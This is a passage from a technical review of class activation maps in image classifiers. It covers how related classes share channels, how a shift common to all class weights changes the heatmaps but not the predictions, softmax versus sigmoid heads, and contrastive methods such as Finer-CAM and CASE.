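Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Network*, removed groups of channels from a 512-channel layer in a scene classifier. Removing as few as 20 could destroy the network's ability to recognise a class. Keeping only those 20 left the accuracy for that class mostly intact. Comparing the sets for related scenes would be a simple way to measure sharing, since two random sets of 20 would have 0.8 channels in common on average.

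They also found that the channels important to the most classes matched human concepts best. This is the best evidence that a shared channel tends to represent a shared concept. But it comes from images of scenes, where the distinction between a part and a setting largely disappears. Trees, for example, are background in a photograph of a bird but part of the content of a forest scene.

### The head and tail of a bird

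Two classes can also share a visible part that the classifier uses little for either. Chen and Sun (2023), in *Extracting Class Activation Maps from Non-Discriminative Features as well*, illustrate this with a ResNet-50 trained on the 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. They compared the 10 channels with the highest weights for "bird" to the 10 most active channels at one bird's head and the 10 most active at its tail. Eight of the highest-weighted channels were among the most active at the head, but only two were among the most active at the tail.

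Two random sets of 10 from the 2,048 channels would share 0.05 channels on average, so even the tail had more overlap than expected by chance. This is a single example, but it shows that a class activation map can be bright on the head and dim on the tail even though both belong to the bird. According to Chen and Sun, this happens because the weights favour the features that best separate the classes. PASCAL VOC has only one bird class, so the head may have a different role in a network that distinguishes hundreds of bird species.

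Chen and Sun's maps for a photograph of a bus show that related classes do not always have overlapping maps. The "car" map highlighted the upper part of the bus and the "train" map highlighted the front, while the "bus" map left both areas out. Chen and Sun infer that the network had learned not to count these areas towards "bus" because they could be mistaken for a car or a train. If so, visible similarity between classes can make their maps overlap less. They note that the problem is worse when there are few classes.

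The same work has evidence that some channels respond to a setting. Chen and Sun grouped the channel activity in individual cells across many images of a class, so that each group represented something like a head or a leg. They counted a group as part of the object only if the classifier gave its average a score above 0.9 for the class. Maps drawn from these groups instead of the class weights covered more of each object but raised the share of false positives from 26.5 to 33.1 percent. They attribute the increase to surroundings such as the railway track in pictures of trains. If they are right, the classifier treated track as strong evidence for "train". Subtracting groups that represented background lowered the share to 29.8 percent, but in one of their failure cases the map still covered the track.

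### Channels reserved for one class

To make explicit which classes use which channels, Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*, trained networks to reserve most channels in the last convolutional layer for one class or a few each. They gave every pair of class and channel a gate, a number between 0 and 1. In some training epochs, the network multiplied each channel by its gate for the correct class, which blocked channels that did not belong to that class. A penalty on the sum of the gates discouraged sharing. After training, the network ran without gates.

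The CIFAR-10 experiments used a ResNet20 with 64 channels in this layer. Across 20 trained networks, each of the ten classes tended to have about six channels to itself, and about four channels were shared. In the network whose accuracy is reported, the gates add up to about one class per channel, which leaves almost no room for sharing.

Removing the channels assigned to "plane" left the network unable to recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10 percent of its channels most active for planes, so its evidence for a class was spread over more channels.

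Liang and colleagues also report that cars and trucks share many features, as do ships and planes. They base this on misclassified images, whose channel activity resembled the gates of the other class in the pair. This is weak evidence of sharing, because an image that the network mistakes for a truck must activate channels that support "truck", whether or not "car" also uses them. The comparison also doesn't show what ships and planes have in common, which could be their shape or a blue background.

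Reserving channels did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the network reached 91.9 percent, compared with 91.7 percent for ordinary training. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 69.8 to 67.8 percent. This may be because the ImageNet network had 512 channels for 1,000 classes, too few for each class to have its own, but Liang and colleagues did not test this explanation with a wider layer.

The penalty was meant to reduce sharing, so the small number of shared channels doesn't measure how much classes share in an ordinary network. The high accuracy on CIFAR-10 does show that a network can separate ten classes with very little sharing. Maps for different classes might overlap less in such a network, because the channels for "dog" should be mostly inactive on a cat. Liang and colleagues tested only whether the maps located objects better, and found that they did for almost all classes.

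### Five channels per class

Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *QPM*, took the opposite approach and forced classes to share. Their network keeps only 50 channels and assigns exactly five to each class, all with a weight of 1. If $S_c$ is the set of channels assigned to class $c$, the class activation map is simply

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_{k \in S_c} f_k(x,y)$$

The method starts from an ordinary trained network and solves an optimisation problem to choose the channels and their assignments to classes together. The solution favours channels whose activity correlates with their assigned classes and avoids selecting channels that serve much the same classes. No two classes may have the same five channels. The network then trains further with the assignments fixed, so that the channels adapt to their classes.

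The Rottweiler and the Doberman share four of their five channels, and each breed's fifth channel is active on the head. Subtracting one map from the other cancels the four shared feature maps and leaves only the difference between the two head channels. The network classified one photograph of a Doberman whose head was not visible as a Rottweiler, an error one would expect if only the head channels differ. The Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird also differ in only one channel, which responds to the red eye that people use to tell the two species apart.

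Most pairs of similar classes share fewer channels than these. Norrenbrock and colleagues took the 25 pairs of bird species most alike in 312 human-labelled attributes, such as bill colour. They divided the sum of the cosines between the class weights by the sum of the cosines between the attributes and got 0.479. A cosine can't exceed 1, so the average cosine between the class weights was at most 0.479. For two sets of five channels, the cosine is the number they share divided by five, so these species shared at most 2.4 of their five channels on average, compared with 0.5 for random sets.

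The table compares the accuracy of this network with that of an ordinary ResNet-50 and three other designs with sparse class weights. SLDD-Model and Q-SENN are earlier designs by the same group that do not restrict the weights to 0 and 1. PIP-Net limits the number of channels per class but uses many channels in total. The last three columns give accuracy in percent on bird species, car models and ImageNet.

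| Network | Total channels (birds) | Channels per class (birds) | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6 | 92.1 | 76.1 |
| PIP-Net | 731 | 12 | 82.0 | 86.5 | – |
| SLDD-Model | 50 | 5 | 84.5 | 91.1 | 72.7 |
| Q-SENN | 50 | 5 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 74.3 |
| QPM | 50 | 5 | 85.1 | 91.8 | 74.2 |

QPM uses 50 channels instead of 2,048 and is only slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, losing 1.5 percentage points on birds, 0.3 on cars and 1.9 on ImageNet. In PIP-Net, by contrast, many channels detect a single class, so we can learn little from its class weights about what different classes have in common.

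The amount of sharing also depends on the network's design, so two networks can recognise the same species about equally well but differ considerably in how similar their class weights are. On the same 25 pairs of birds, the ratio was 0.234 for Q-SENN and 0.479 for QPM, although their accuracy differed by only 0.4 points.

Explicitly sharing channels between classes doesn't guarantee that each channel has a single meaning. With 200 bird species and 50 channels, each channel serves 20 classes on average, and with 1,000 ImageNet classes it serves 100. It's hard to think of 50 visual concepts that each fit 100 ImageNet classes and together separate all 1,000. Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that channels with several meanings are still likely and hard to measure. They cropped each bird photograph to the bird, so shared settings may affect the bird results less than usual.

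### Splitting channels with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to separate the meanings of a polysemantic channel after training. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rebuild the channel activity in a cell from a few items in a large dictionary. Each item, called a feature, is a direction $d_j$ in the space of channels, and $z_j(x,y)$ is its strength in the cell. If the reconstruction is good, $f(x,y) \approx \sum_j z_j(x,y)\, d_j$, apart from a constant, and the class activation map becomes

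$$M_c(x,y) \approx \sum_j (w_c^\top d_j)\, z_j(x,y)$$

The weight of feature $j$ for class $c$ is $w_c^\top d_j$. One could use these weights to split the overlap between two maps into the contributions of individual features, then check whether each feature responds to a part, a setting or something else.

Recent studies have found both shared and class-specific features. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports how often two example features are active in each class. One is closely tied to gull-like classes, and the other responds to a head or throat attribute across classes. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (2025) applied a related method to Fashion-MNIST and found that boots, sandals and sneakers shared a heel feature. Classes in the same category also had highly correlated features. However, that method uses class labels in training,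 so its features may reflect the labels more than an ordinary classifier's would.

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a ConvNeXt to recognise closely related classes of aircraft, and a sparse autoencoder on the activity of its final feature stage. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of aircraft. Sharma also suppressed selected features and measured the effect on the logits to test whether the classifier uses them. Some features still had several meanings, and their locations remained coarse.

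Nobody appears to have published a count of the features that related classes share in this sense, and any such count would depend on the autoencoder. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) compared four types of autoencoder on ten ImageNet classes. With one type, called SpaDE, single features picked out some classes perfectly, including "tench" and "French horn". With the other three, features were less specific to one class, and many more of them were active together. A count of shared features would need to be similar across several types of autoencoder before one could attribute it to the classifier.

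## The part of every map that the softmax ignores

In a softmax classifier, only the differences between classes affect the probabilities. A weight therefore has no meaning by itself, although comparing the weights of two classes assumes that it does. Adding the same vector to every class's weights leaves all predictions unchanged but adds the same pattern to every class activation map.

### Adding one vector to every class

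Let $u$ be any list of numbers, one per channel, and add it to every class weight vector. If $h$ is the pooled channel activity of an image, each logit changes from $S_c$ to $S_c + u^\top h$. The added number varies from image to image, but on any one image it is the same for all classes, so it cancels in the softmax:

$$\frac{\exp(S_c + u^\top h)}{\sum_d \exp(S_d + u^\top h)} = \frac{e^{u^\top h}\exp(S_c)}{e^{u^\top h}\sum_d \exp(S_d)} = P_c$$

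Nothing cancels in the maps. The map of class $c$ becomes

$$M_c(x,y) + \sum_k u_k f_k(x,y)$$

and the second term is the same for every class. A change of this kind is a *common shift*. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) includes a numerical check with ten classes, 1,000 random inputs and 100 random shifts, each combined with a reversible mixing of the channels. The largest change in any probability was about $3 \times 10^{-14}$, which is rounding error.

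The four-cell bird example shows how much a common shift can change the overlap. The cells are head, body, wing and background. Channel 1 detects blue plumage, channel 2 a wing mark and channel 3 leaves.

| Change to both classes | Map of P | Map of Q | Logits | Cosine of the maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 4, 3.5, 0) | (2, 4, 0.5, 0) | 9.5 and 6.5 | 0.85 |
| Add 2 to the weight of channel 3 | (2, 4, 3.5, 4) | (2, 4, 0.5, 4) | 13.5 and 10.5 | 0.90 |
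| Subtract 1 from the weight of channel 1 | (0, 0, 1.5, 0) | (0, 0, −1.5, 0) | 1.5 and −1.5 | −1 |

The logits are 3 apart in every row, so P always has a probability of 95 percent, and the rows also give the same predictions on all other images. In the second row, the leaves are as bright as the bird's body in both maps, although they don't help separate the species. In the third row, the blue plumage has disappeared, and the displayed map of Q is blank because it has no positive values. The cosine of the two weight vectors also changes, from 0.60 in the first row to 0.90 in the second and −1 in the third, so measurements of weight similarity can differ even when the predictions are the same.

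For any two classes $c$ and $d$, subtracting the average of their weight vectors, $(w_c + w_d)/2$, from every class leaves the pair with the weights $(w_c - w_d)/2$ and $-(w_c - w_d)/2$. Their maps are then exact opposites on every image, however similar they were before. Shifting every class's weight by a very large amount in a channel that is active in the image instead pushes the cosine between the maps towards 1. The same shift applies to all classes, so it can't set the overlap of each pair separately. Still, two classifiers that make the same predictions on every image can have very different overlap between the maps of the same two classes.

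The difference between two raw maps does not depend on the shift. In all three rows, subtracting Q from P gives (0, 0, 3, 0), so the distance between the maps (the square root of the summed squared differences) is always 3. A study that reported distances between raw maps as well as cosines would have one measure that depends only on the classifier's predictions and feature maps.

### Heatmaps changed on purpose

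Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) make the most general form of this argument in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding the same function $g$ of the image to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, but adds the gradient of $g$ to each logit's gradient. They conclude that the logits of single classes and their gradients "are meaningless on their own". They study gradients with respect to pixels, but Grad-CAM also computes its channel weights from the gradient of one logit.

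Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*. They took a VGG19 network trained on ImageNet, added up the activity of all channels in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities were unchanged, but the Grad-CAM map for "soccer ball" moved from the ball to the upper left corner of the photograph. The maps for "maze" on the same photograph and for a dog in another picture moved to the same corner.

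The highlight in the corner is surprising under the usual Grad-CAM formula. Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradients over all $Z$ cells, so the extra term should raise every channel weight by $10/Z$. That would add a multiple of the channels' summed activity to the map, with the largest increase where the network responds most. A highlight in the corner suggests either strong activity there or an implementation that keeps each cell's gradients separate. In either case, the added pattern is the same for every class and does not affect the prediction.

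Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, trained a linear layer on the output of a frozen network, then compared it with a second layer that differed only in having the same shift added to every class's weights. They made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which, like class activation mapping, starts from the score of a single class. To score the maps, they pasted images of different classes into a grid and measured how much of a map's positive total fell on the right image. For the class "bighorn", the first layer scored 65.7 percent and the second 11.9 percent.

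These constructed cases show what can happen to a heatmap, but not whether it happens after ordinary training. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas suspect that it could also happen by accident, because two equally good training runs could end with the same probabilities but different logit gradients. They generally prefer to explain the probability instead of the logit.

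### What training does to the average weight

Under the update rule in the section on class weights, the changes to the class weight vectors add up to zero at every step. Ordinary training therefore preserves the network's initial common shift, which determines which of the equivalent classifiers it produces.

That shift is small to begin with. Networks usually start from random weights, and the average of 1,000 independent random vectors is only about 3 percent as long as a typical one of them. *Weight decay*, a standard part of training that shrinks all weights a little at every step, then removes most of what is left. It amounts to a penalty on the total squared length of the weight vectors. If $\bar w$ is their average over all $C$ classes, a common shift changes this total to

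$$\sum_c \|w_c + u\|^2 = \sum_c \|w_c - \bar w\|^2 + C\,\|\bar w + u\|^2$$

All these versions make the same predictions, and the penalty is lowest when $u = -\bar w$, which makes the average weight vector zero.

In *Neural Mechanics*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020) derived that, with plain gradient descent and weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the sum of the class weights shrinks by the factor $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $t$ is the learning rate times the number of steps. This factor doesn't depend on the images or the task. When they trained VGG-16 on Tiny ImageNet, the measured sums followed the predicted curves almost exactly.

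The decay can be slow. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, the sum still has 37 percent of its starting value after 100,000 steps. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, makes the decay about ten times as fast at its usual setting of 0.9, leaving less than 0.01 percent after the same number of steps.

When the average weight vector is zero, the maps of all classes add up to zero in every cell. Each map then shows how much more the cell supports its class than it supports the average class. The logits also average to zero on every image, apart from any bias, and the probabilities determine them completely:

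$$S_c = \log P_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_d \log P_d$$

This answers much of the objection from Srinivas and Fleuret. A single logit would be meaningless if any function could be added to it, but after this kind of training, each set of probabilities determines the logit's value. An unaltered network also has no connection like the one Lerma and Lucas built. Anything its logits share must pass through the average class weight vector or the bias. Lerma and Lucas are right that further training would not undo their change, but only because weight decay doesn't affect their fixed multiplier of 10.

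Srinivas and Fleuret propose another reason why gradients look sensible. A classifier's logits can also serve as a rough model of what images of each class look like, and they suggest that gradients are informative when this model fits the real images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with an extra term that improved or worsened the fit. Gradients became better at picking out pixels the network could do without when the fit improved, and worse when it worsened. But the extra term depends on single logits, so unlike the ordinary loss it can change the part that all classes share. The experiment shows that this part can matter when training changes it, but it is weaker evidence about networks trained in the usual way, where weight decay is the main influence on that part.

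### Two blue birds among green ones

The maps for related classes still look alike after the common shift is removed. Suppose the network in the four-cell example also classifies two green species, T and V. Both have a weight of −1 for blue plumage and 0 for the wing mark, and the weight for leaves is 0.5 for T and −0.5 for V. The four weight vectors now add up to zero, so training with weight decay would approach the unshifted version in the first row of the table.

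On the same photograph, the map of T is (−2, −4, −2, 1). Its cosine with the map of P is −0.95, while the maps of P and Q still have a cosine of 0.85. Blue plumage raises both P and Q above the average class, so both maps are high on the bird. In this case the overlap comes from something the two classes share, at least relative to the other classes in the network.

If T and V were blue too, with the same weight of 1 for channel 1, the average weight for that channel would be 1, and weight decay would remove that average from all four classes. P and Q would be left with only the wing mark, so their maps would be opposites. The maps keep only the evidence that some classes have and others lack. In a classifier for hundreds of bird species, features common to nearly all birds should therefore count for little in the maps of the Blue Grosbeak and the Grandala, but blue plumage should count for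 a lot because most of the other species don't have it.

The average also depends on how the dataset's classes are defined. ImageNet has separate classes for more than a hundred dog breeds, so dog features contribute more to the average, and a dog-face channel stands out less in a terrier's map, than if ImageNet had a single class for dogs.

### Optimisers that break the cancellation

The argument about the average weight depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers, divides each weight's step by an estimate of how large that weight's gradients have recently been. The weights that connect one channel to different classes then have different divisors, so their steps no longer add up to zero.

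The extreme case is an optimiser that uses only the sign of each gradient. For each photograph, it raises the correct class's weight in an active channel by the learning rate $\eta$ and lowers every other class's weight by the same amount. With ten classes, the sum of the channel's weights falls by $8\eta$, whereas plain gradient descent would leave it unchanged.

Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, summed the class weight vectors in more than 3,900 training runs and measured the sum's squared length divided by the number of classes. For a small ResNet trained on Fashion-MNIST, this value fell by more than 99.5 percent with ordinary gradient descent and by 81 percent with Adam. With AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay directly to the weights rather than through the gradient, it rose to 5.33, about three times the starting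 value of the other runs. They also prove that, in a simplified model with sign-based steps, the sum settles at a nonzero value when decay acts directly on the weights.

AdamW is a standard choice for vision transformers and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt, so the exception covers many networks in current use. The problem also occurs in language models, where *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025) traces a drift in the average word vector to the same cause.

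These results don't show how much a common shift alters real heatmaps, because Zhao and colleagues drew no maps and their measure depends on the scale of the weights. Accuracy also doesn't reveal a common shift. When they moved step by step from AdamW to Adam on handwritten digits, the sum of the weights shrank but accuracy on new images hardly changed.

Anyone who has the weights of a softmax classifier with a linear last layer can remove the part of the maps that the softmax ignores. Subtracting the average of the class weights from each class's weights before drawing the maps does this without changing any prediction. The overlap studies described earlier appear not to have done this. It could matter for the classifiers of Zhang and colleagues, since their optimiser also rescales each step.

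### Training each class separately

A classifier can also replace the softmax with a *sigmoid* head, which turns each logit into its own probability, $1/(1 + e^{-S_c})$, and so makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. A common shift changes these probabilities. In the first row of the four-cell table, a sigmoid head would give both species probabilities above 99 percent. In the third row, it would give P 82 percent and Q 18 percent. Training with a sigmoid head penalises any common shift that makes wrong classes more likely.

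Gairola and colleagues tested whether this leads to better heatmaps by training two linear layers on the same frozen features, one with a softmax and one with sigmoids. For Grad-CAM on a ResNet-50 trained with ImageNet labels, switching from the softmax to sigmoids raised the share of the map on the correct image in the grid from 16 to 42 percent, while accuracy stayed at about 75.5 percent. For layer-wise relevance propagation on features from DINO, which trains without labels, the share rose from 52 to 92 percent. Grad-CAM did not improve consistently on ordinary networks trained without labels.

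The features are the same in both conditions, so the gain must come from the last layer. Gairola and colleagues suspect that the common shift causes it, and their use of Adam makes that plausible. But sigmoid training also changes the differences between classes, which a common shift can't do. Subtracting the average weight from the softmax layer and scoring its maps again would separate the two effects.

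Oh and Noh go further and attribute two faults in class activation maps to the softmax. A common shift can brighten or dim a channel in every map. It can also turn positive weights negative, so a weight's sign no longer shows whether the channel supports the class. To fix this, they keep the trained network and its softmax for classification, but draw the map using a copy of the last layer trained with sigmoids. They also set all negative weights in the copy to zero.

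Their main test multiplies the photograph by the map, which darkens everything the map leaves out, and measures how far the score of the predicted class falls. A smaller average drop should mean the map kept the parts of the photograph that the network uses. The table gives the drop in percent, first for the softmax layer and then for the sigmoid copy.

| Network and method | Bird species (CUB-200-2011) | Car models (Stanford Cars) |
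|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CAM | 44.17 → 13.86 | 48.86 → 3.77 |
| ResNet-50, Grad-CAM | 46.38 → 19.07 | 29.53 → 3.66 |
| VGG-16, CAM | 45.36 → 37.20 | 31.45 → 43.58 |
| VGG-16, Grad-CAM | 38.88 → 35.66 | 56.10 → 9.96 |

Across the five methods tested, the drop became smaller in 17 of 20 comparisons. The largest increase was 12 points, for VGG-16 with CAM on cars.

The gains are hard to interpret because a map that is bright everywhere leaves the photograph intact and has a drop of zero. Maps made only from positive weights have no negative areas and may just cover more of the picture. CAM and Grad-CAM should also give the same map on ResNet-50, but their drops on cars before the change are 48.86 and 29.53 percent, so something other than the method must differ between the two rows.

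Oh and Noh's tests suggest that much of the benefit comes from removing the negative weights. On ImageNet, they measured how often ResNet-50 predicted the right class and its CAM map also gave a good box. The rate was 47.7 percent with the softmax layer, 49.4 percent with the sigmoid copy without negative weights, and only 39.8 percent with the copy when those weights were kept. Grad-CAM on VGG-16 is a counterexample, since the sigmoid copy raised the score from 37.0 to 43.2 percent even with the negative weights. They did not report results for a softmax layer without negative weights, which would show whether the sigmoids are needed at all.

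For related classes, removing negative weights can increase the overlap between maps. In the four-cell example, the only negative weight is the −0.5 that counts the wing mark against Q. Setting it to zero changes the map of Q to (2, 4, 2, 0) and raises its cosine with the map of P from 0.85 to 0.97. Such a map may cover the bird better, but it omits some of the evidence that separates the two species.

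### The case against sigmoids

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2022) conclude the opposite in *Class Re-Activation Maps for Weakly-Supervised Semantic Segmentation*, where they attribute maps that mix up classes to the sigmoid. Their task is to outline objects in photographs when the training labels only list which objects are present. A photograph can have several labels, so networks for this task normally use sigmoids. The resulting map for "cow" often extends onto a horse.

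Their explanation starts from a photograph in which the right class and a similar wrong class have the same logit. The softmax gives each a probability of about one half, so the next training step raises the right class's logit and lowers the wrong one's by equal amounts. Sigmoid training doesn't compare the two classes directly, so the step for each class depends on the level of its own logit. If both logits are 10, each class has a probability of 99.995 percent, and the step lowers the wrong class's logit but hardly raises the right one's. If both are −10, the step raises the right class's logit but hardly lowers the wrong one's.

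To test this, they trained networks on MS COCO photographs that each show a single kind of object. With all 80 classes, the softmax and sigmoid networks were equally accurate, but the softmax network's maps matched the objects better. With only five hoofed animals, including horses and cows, the sigmoid network was also less accurate than the softmax network, and the difference in map quality was larger.

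A softmax alone doesn't work for photographs with several labels because it makes the correct classes compete. Chen and colleagues therefore built a multi-step method called ReCAM.

1. Train the network with sigmoids and draw the map of each class that is present.
2. Multiply the feature maps by one class map at a time, which leaves mainly the features of that class.
3. Train a second linear layer with a softmax to name the class from these features, and let this training adjust the rest of the network too.
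4. Draw new maps from the adjusted network.

The maps' score is their average intersection over union with hand-drawn outlines. It rose from 48.8 to 54.8 percent on PASCAL VOC and from 33.1 to 34.6 percent on MS COCO. Replacing the sigmoids entirely with a softmax lowered it to 44.6 percent on VOC and 27.9 percent on COCO.

The new class weights explain only part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues drew the final maps with the sigmoid layer's weights instead of the softmax layer's, the score on PASCAL VOC was still 52.1 percent, which preserved more than half of the improvement. On MS COCO, the sigmoid layer's weights gave the best result of all. Much of the benefit must therefore come from changes to the feature maps.

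### How both complaints can be right

The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it leaves their common level open. Oh and Noh, who work with photographs that have one label each, object to this because a change in that level can brighten or dim a whole map without affecting the prediction. Sigmoids determine the level of each logit but don't compare one class with another. Chen and colleagues object to the lack of comparison because, in photographs that may contain both a cow and a horse, it lets features of one animal support the other.

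The two groups also measure success differently. Oh and Noh mostly test whether a map keeps what the network needs for its top prediction, while Chen and colleagues test whether it matches an object's outline. Neither group measures how similar the maps of two related classes are on the same image. The test with hoofed animals comes closest, but its score would also improve if the map for "horse" covered more of the horse. Gairola and colleagues use grids that put each class in a separate image, so the maps can move apart without getting better at distinguishing two species when both are mapped on the same bird.

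Their frozen features would still be a good starting point for a direct comparison. One could train a softmax layer and a sigmoid layer on them and draw each layer's maps for two related species on the same photographs. Before drawing the maps, one would need to subtract the average weight across classes from each class's weights in the softmax layer, because otherwise a shift common to all classes could alone make one layer's maps overlap more than the other's.

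## Mapping the difference between two chosen classes

An ordinary class activation map of the Blue Grosbeak photograph shows the evidence for Blue Grosbeak, which correctly includes the blue body. It doesn't show why the network chose Blue Grosbeak rather than Grandala. In *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) write such questions as "Why P, rather than Q?" and illustrate them with a photograph of a spoonbill. Grad-CAM highlights the bird's body, but a spoonbill differs from a flamingo in the neck, which is longer and S-shaped in flamingos.

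In a softmax classifier, the ratio of two classes' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits:

$$\frac{P_c}{P_d} = \exp(S_c - S_d)$$

An ordinary map spreads one logit over the grid. A *contrastive map* spreads the difference between two logits, or something close to it.

### Subtracting part of the rival's weights

Finer-CAM, the method of Zhang and colleagues, changes only the quantity that Grad-CAM explains. It replaces the logit $S_c$ with $S_c - g\,S_d$, where $d$ is a rival class and $g$ sets the strength of the comparison. In a network that ends in pooling and one linear layer, the channel weights become $w_c - g\,w_d$, and the map before clipping is

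$$\sum_k (w_k^c - g\,w_k^d)\, f_k(x,y) = M_c(x,y) - g\,M_d(x,y)$$

The method needs the rival class's weights but no photograph of that class. The four cells in the bird example are head, body, wing and background. Class P has weights of 1 for blue plumage and 0.5 for the wing mark, and class Q has weights of 1 and −0.5.

| Strength $g$ | Combined weights (plumage, wing mark) | Map of P against Q |
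|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary map) | 1 and 0.5 | (2, 4, 3.5, 0) |
| 0.6 | 0.4 and 0.8 | (0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 0) |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | (0, 0, 3, 0) |

At $g = 0.6$, the default that Zhang and colleagues use, the peak moves from the body to the wing. In this example, any strength above one seventh moves it.

By default, Finer-CAM compares a class with three similar classes and averages the results before clipping. Every step up to that point is linear, so this is the same as a single comparison with an average rival:

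$$M_c(x,y) - \frac{g}{3}\sum_{t=1}^{3} M_{d_t}(x,y)$$

### Letting the weights set the strength

CASE, the method of Williamson and colleagues, calculates how much to subtract. It takes the gradient $\gamma_c$ of the target's logit with respect to the feature maps and the average $\bar\gamma$ of the same gradients for three rivals. It then removes the part of $\gamma_c$ that lies along $\bar\gamma$:

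$$\gamma_c^{\perp} = \gamma_c - \frac{\langle \gamma_c, \bar\gamma \rangle}{\|\bar\gamma\|^2}\,\bar\gamma$$

CASE takes the gradient for the target class, removes the part that lies along the average gradient of its rival classes, and uses the remainder to weight the feature maps. The rivals are the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target on validation images, so they are the same for every photograph of a class.

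With pooling and a linear layer, the gradient in every cell is the same multiple of the class weight vector. For a single rival, the projection therefore leaves

$$w_c - \frac{w_c^\top w_d}{\|w_d\|^2}\, w_d$$

which is Finer-CAM with $g = w_c^\top w_d / \|w_d\|^2$. If the two weight vectors are equally long, this strength is their cosine. In the bird example it is $(1 - 0.25)/1.25 = 0.6$, so CASE and Finer-CAM give the same map.

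CASE subtracts almost all of a rival class whose weights are nearly the same as the target's, and nothing of one whose weights are orthogonal to them. In the earlier example, it can't separate the maps of classes R and S, which look identical because plumage and outline are active in the same cells. In a network with complete neural collapse, where all class weight vectors are almost at right angles to each other, CASE would return almost the ordinary map.

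If the target's weights are almost parallel to the average rival's, the projection leaves little of the gradient. Williamson and colleagues checked 4,774 maps and found no remainder shorter than one ten-thousandth of the original gradient, but this rules out only near-perfect matches. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.99 would pass the check because they leave a remainder 14 percent as long as the original. Rescaling then brings the faint map to full brightness.

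### Full strength and the common shift

A common shift $u$, added to every class weight vector, changes the contrastive map by

$$(1 - g)\sum_k u_k f_k(x,y)$$

Only $g = 1$ completely removes the pattern, which has no effect on the predictions. At $g = 0.6$, 40 percent of it remains in the map. The following table shows the results of applying the methods to three versions of the bird classifier that make the same predictions on every image.

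| Change to both classes | Finer-CAM, $g = 0.6$ | CASE, one rival | Full difference, $g = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 0) | (0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
| Add 2 to the weight for leaves | (0.8, 1.6, 3.2, 1.6) | (0.19, 0.38, 3.05, 0.38) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |
| Subtract 1 from the weight for plumage | (0, 0, 2.4, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0) |

CASE fails completely in the last row because the two weight vectors point in opposite directions. All of the target's gradient therefore lies along the rival's, and the projection removes it. A network trained on only two classes, with weights that start at zero, would have opposite weight vectors like these.

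Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, use the full difference for this reason. They prove that the differences determine the probability of a class:

$$P_c = \frac{1}{\sum_d \exp\big(-\sum_{x,y} (M_c(x,y) - M_d(x,y))\big)}$$

For P and Q this gives $1/(1 + e^{-3})$, or 95 percent, as before. No single ordinary map contains enough information to calculate it.

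Setpal and Liu also used the difference maps in training, penalising a network for any difference outside the object. This requires a rough outline of the object in each training image. On ImageNet objects with replaced backgrounds, the penalty raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 74.8 to 75.8 percent. Two older methods that steer ordinary heatmaps towards the object reached 73.8 and 74.8 percent. The result is only modest support for difference maps, because the gain is small, accuracy on normal photographs fell by about one point, and the older methods use different loss functions.

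Partial subtraction has a second drawback when the comparison is reversed. The map $M_Q - g M_P$ is meant to show what in the photograph supports Q rather than P. At $g = 0.6$ it is (0.8, 1.6, −1.6, 0). After clipping, the body is the brightest cell, which wrongly suggests that blue plumage favors Q when it supports both species equally. At $g = 1$ the clipped map is correctly blank. Zhang and colleagues subtract at full strength when they compare in this direction.

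### Subtracting finished heatmaps

Displayed maps have been clipped and rescaled, so subtracting one from another can highlight the wrong feature and is not a substitute for subtracting weights. In the earlier example of the wing close-up, the raw maps are (0, 1, 6, 0) for P and (0, 1, −2, 0) for Q. The body adds 1 to both logits, so it doesn't favour either species. But the displayed maps are (0, 0.17, 1, 0) for P and (0, 1, 0, 0) for Q, because the body has Q's only positive value. Subtracting P's displayed map from Q's leaves 0.83 on the body, which a reader would take as evidence for Q. If two raw maps differ only in scale, as in the earlier calculation for Blue Grosbeak and Grandala, subtracting the displayed maps gives zero everywhere.

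### How well Finer-CAM finds the difference

Zhang and colleagues introduced a score called the *relative confidence drop*. They mask the brightest pixels of a map and compare the network's confidence in the target $c$ and its most similar class $d$ before and after:

$$RD = (p_c - p_c^{*}) - (p_d - p_d^{*})$$

The asterisk marks the values after masking. If confidence in the target class falls from 0.9 to 0.6 while confidence in the rival class rises from 0.05 to 0.15, the score is $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. A map of features that both classes use should score lower, because masking those features reduces both confidences.

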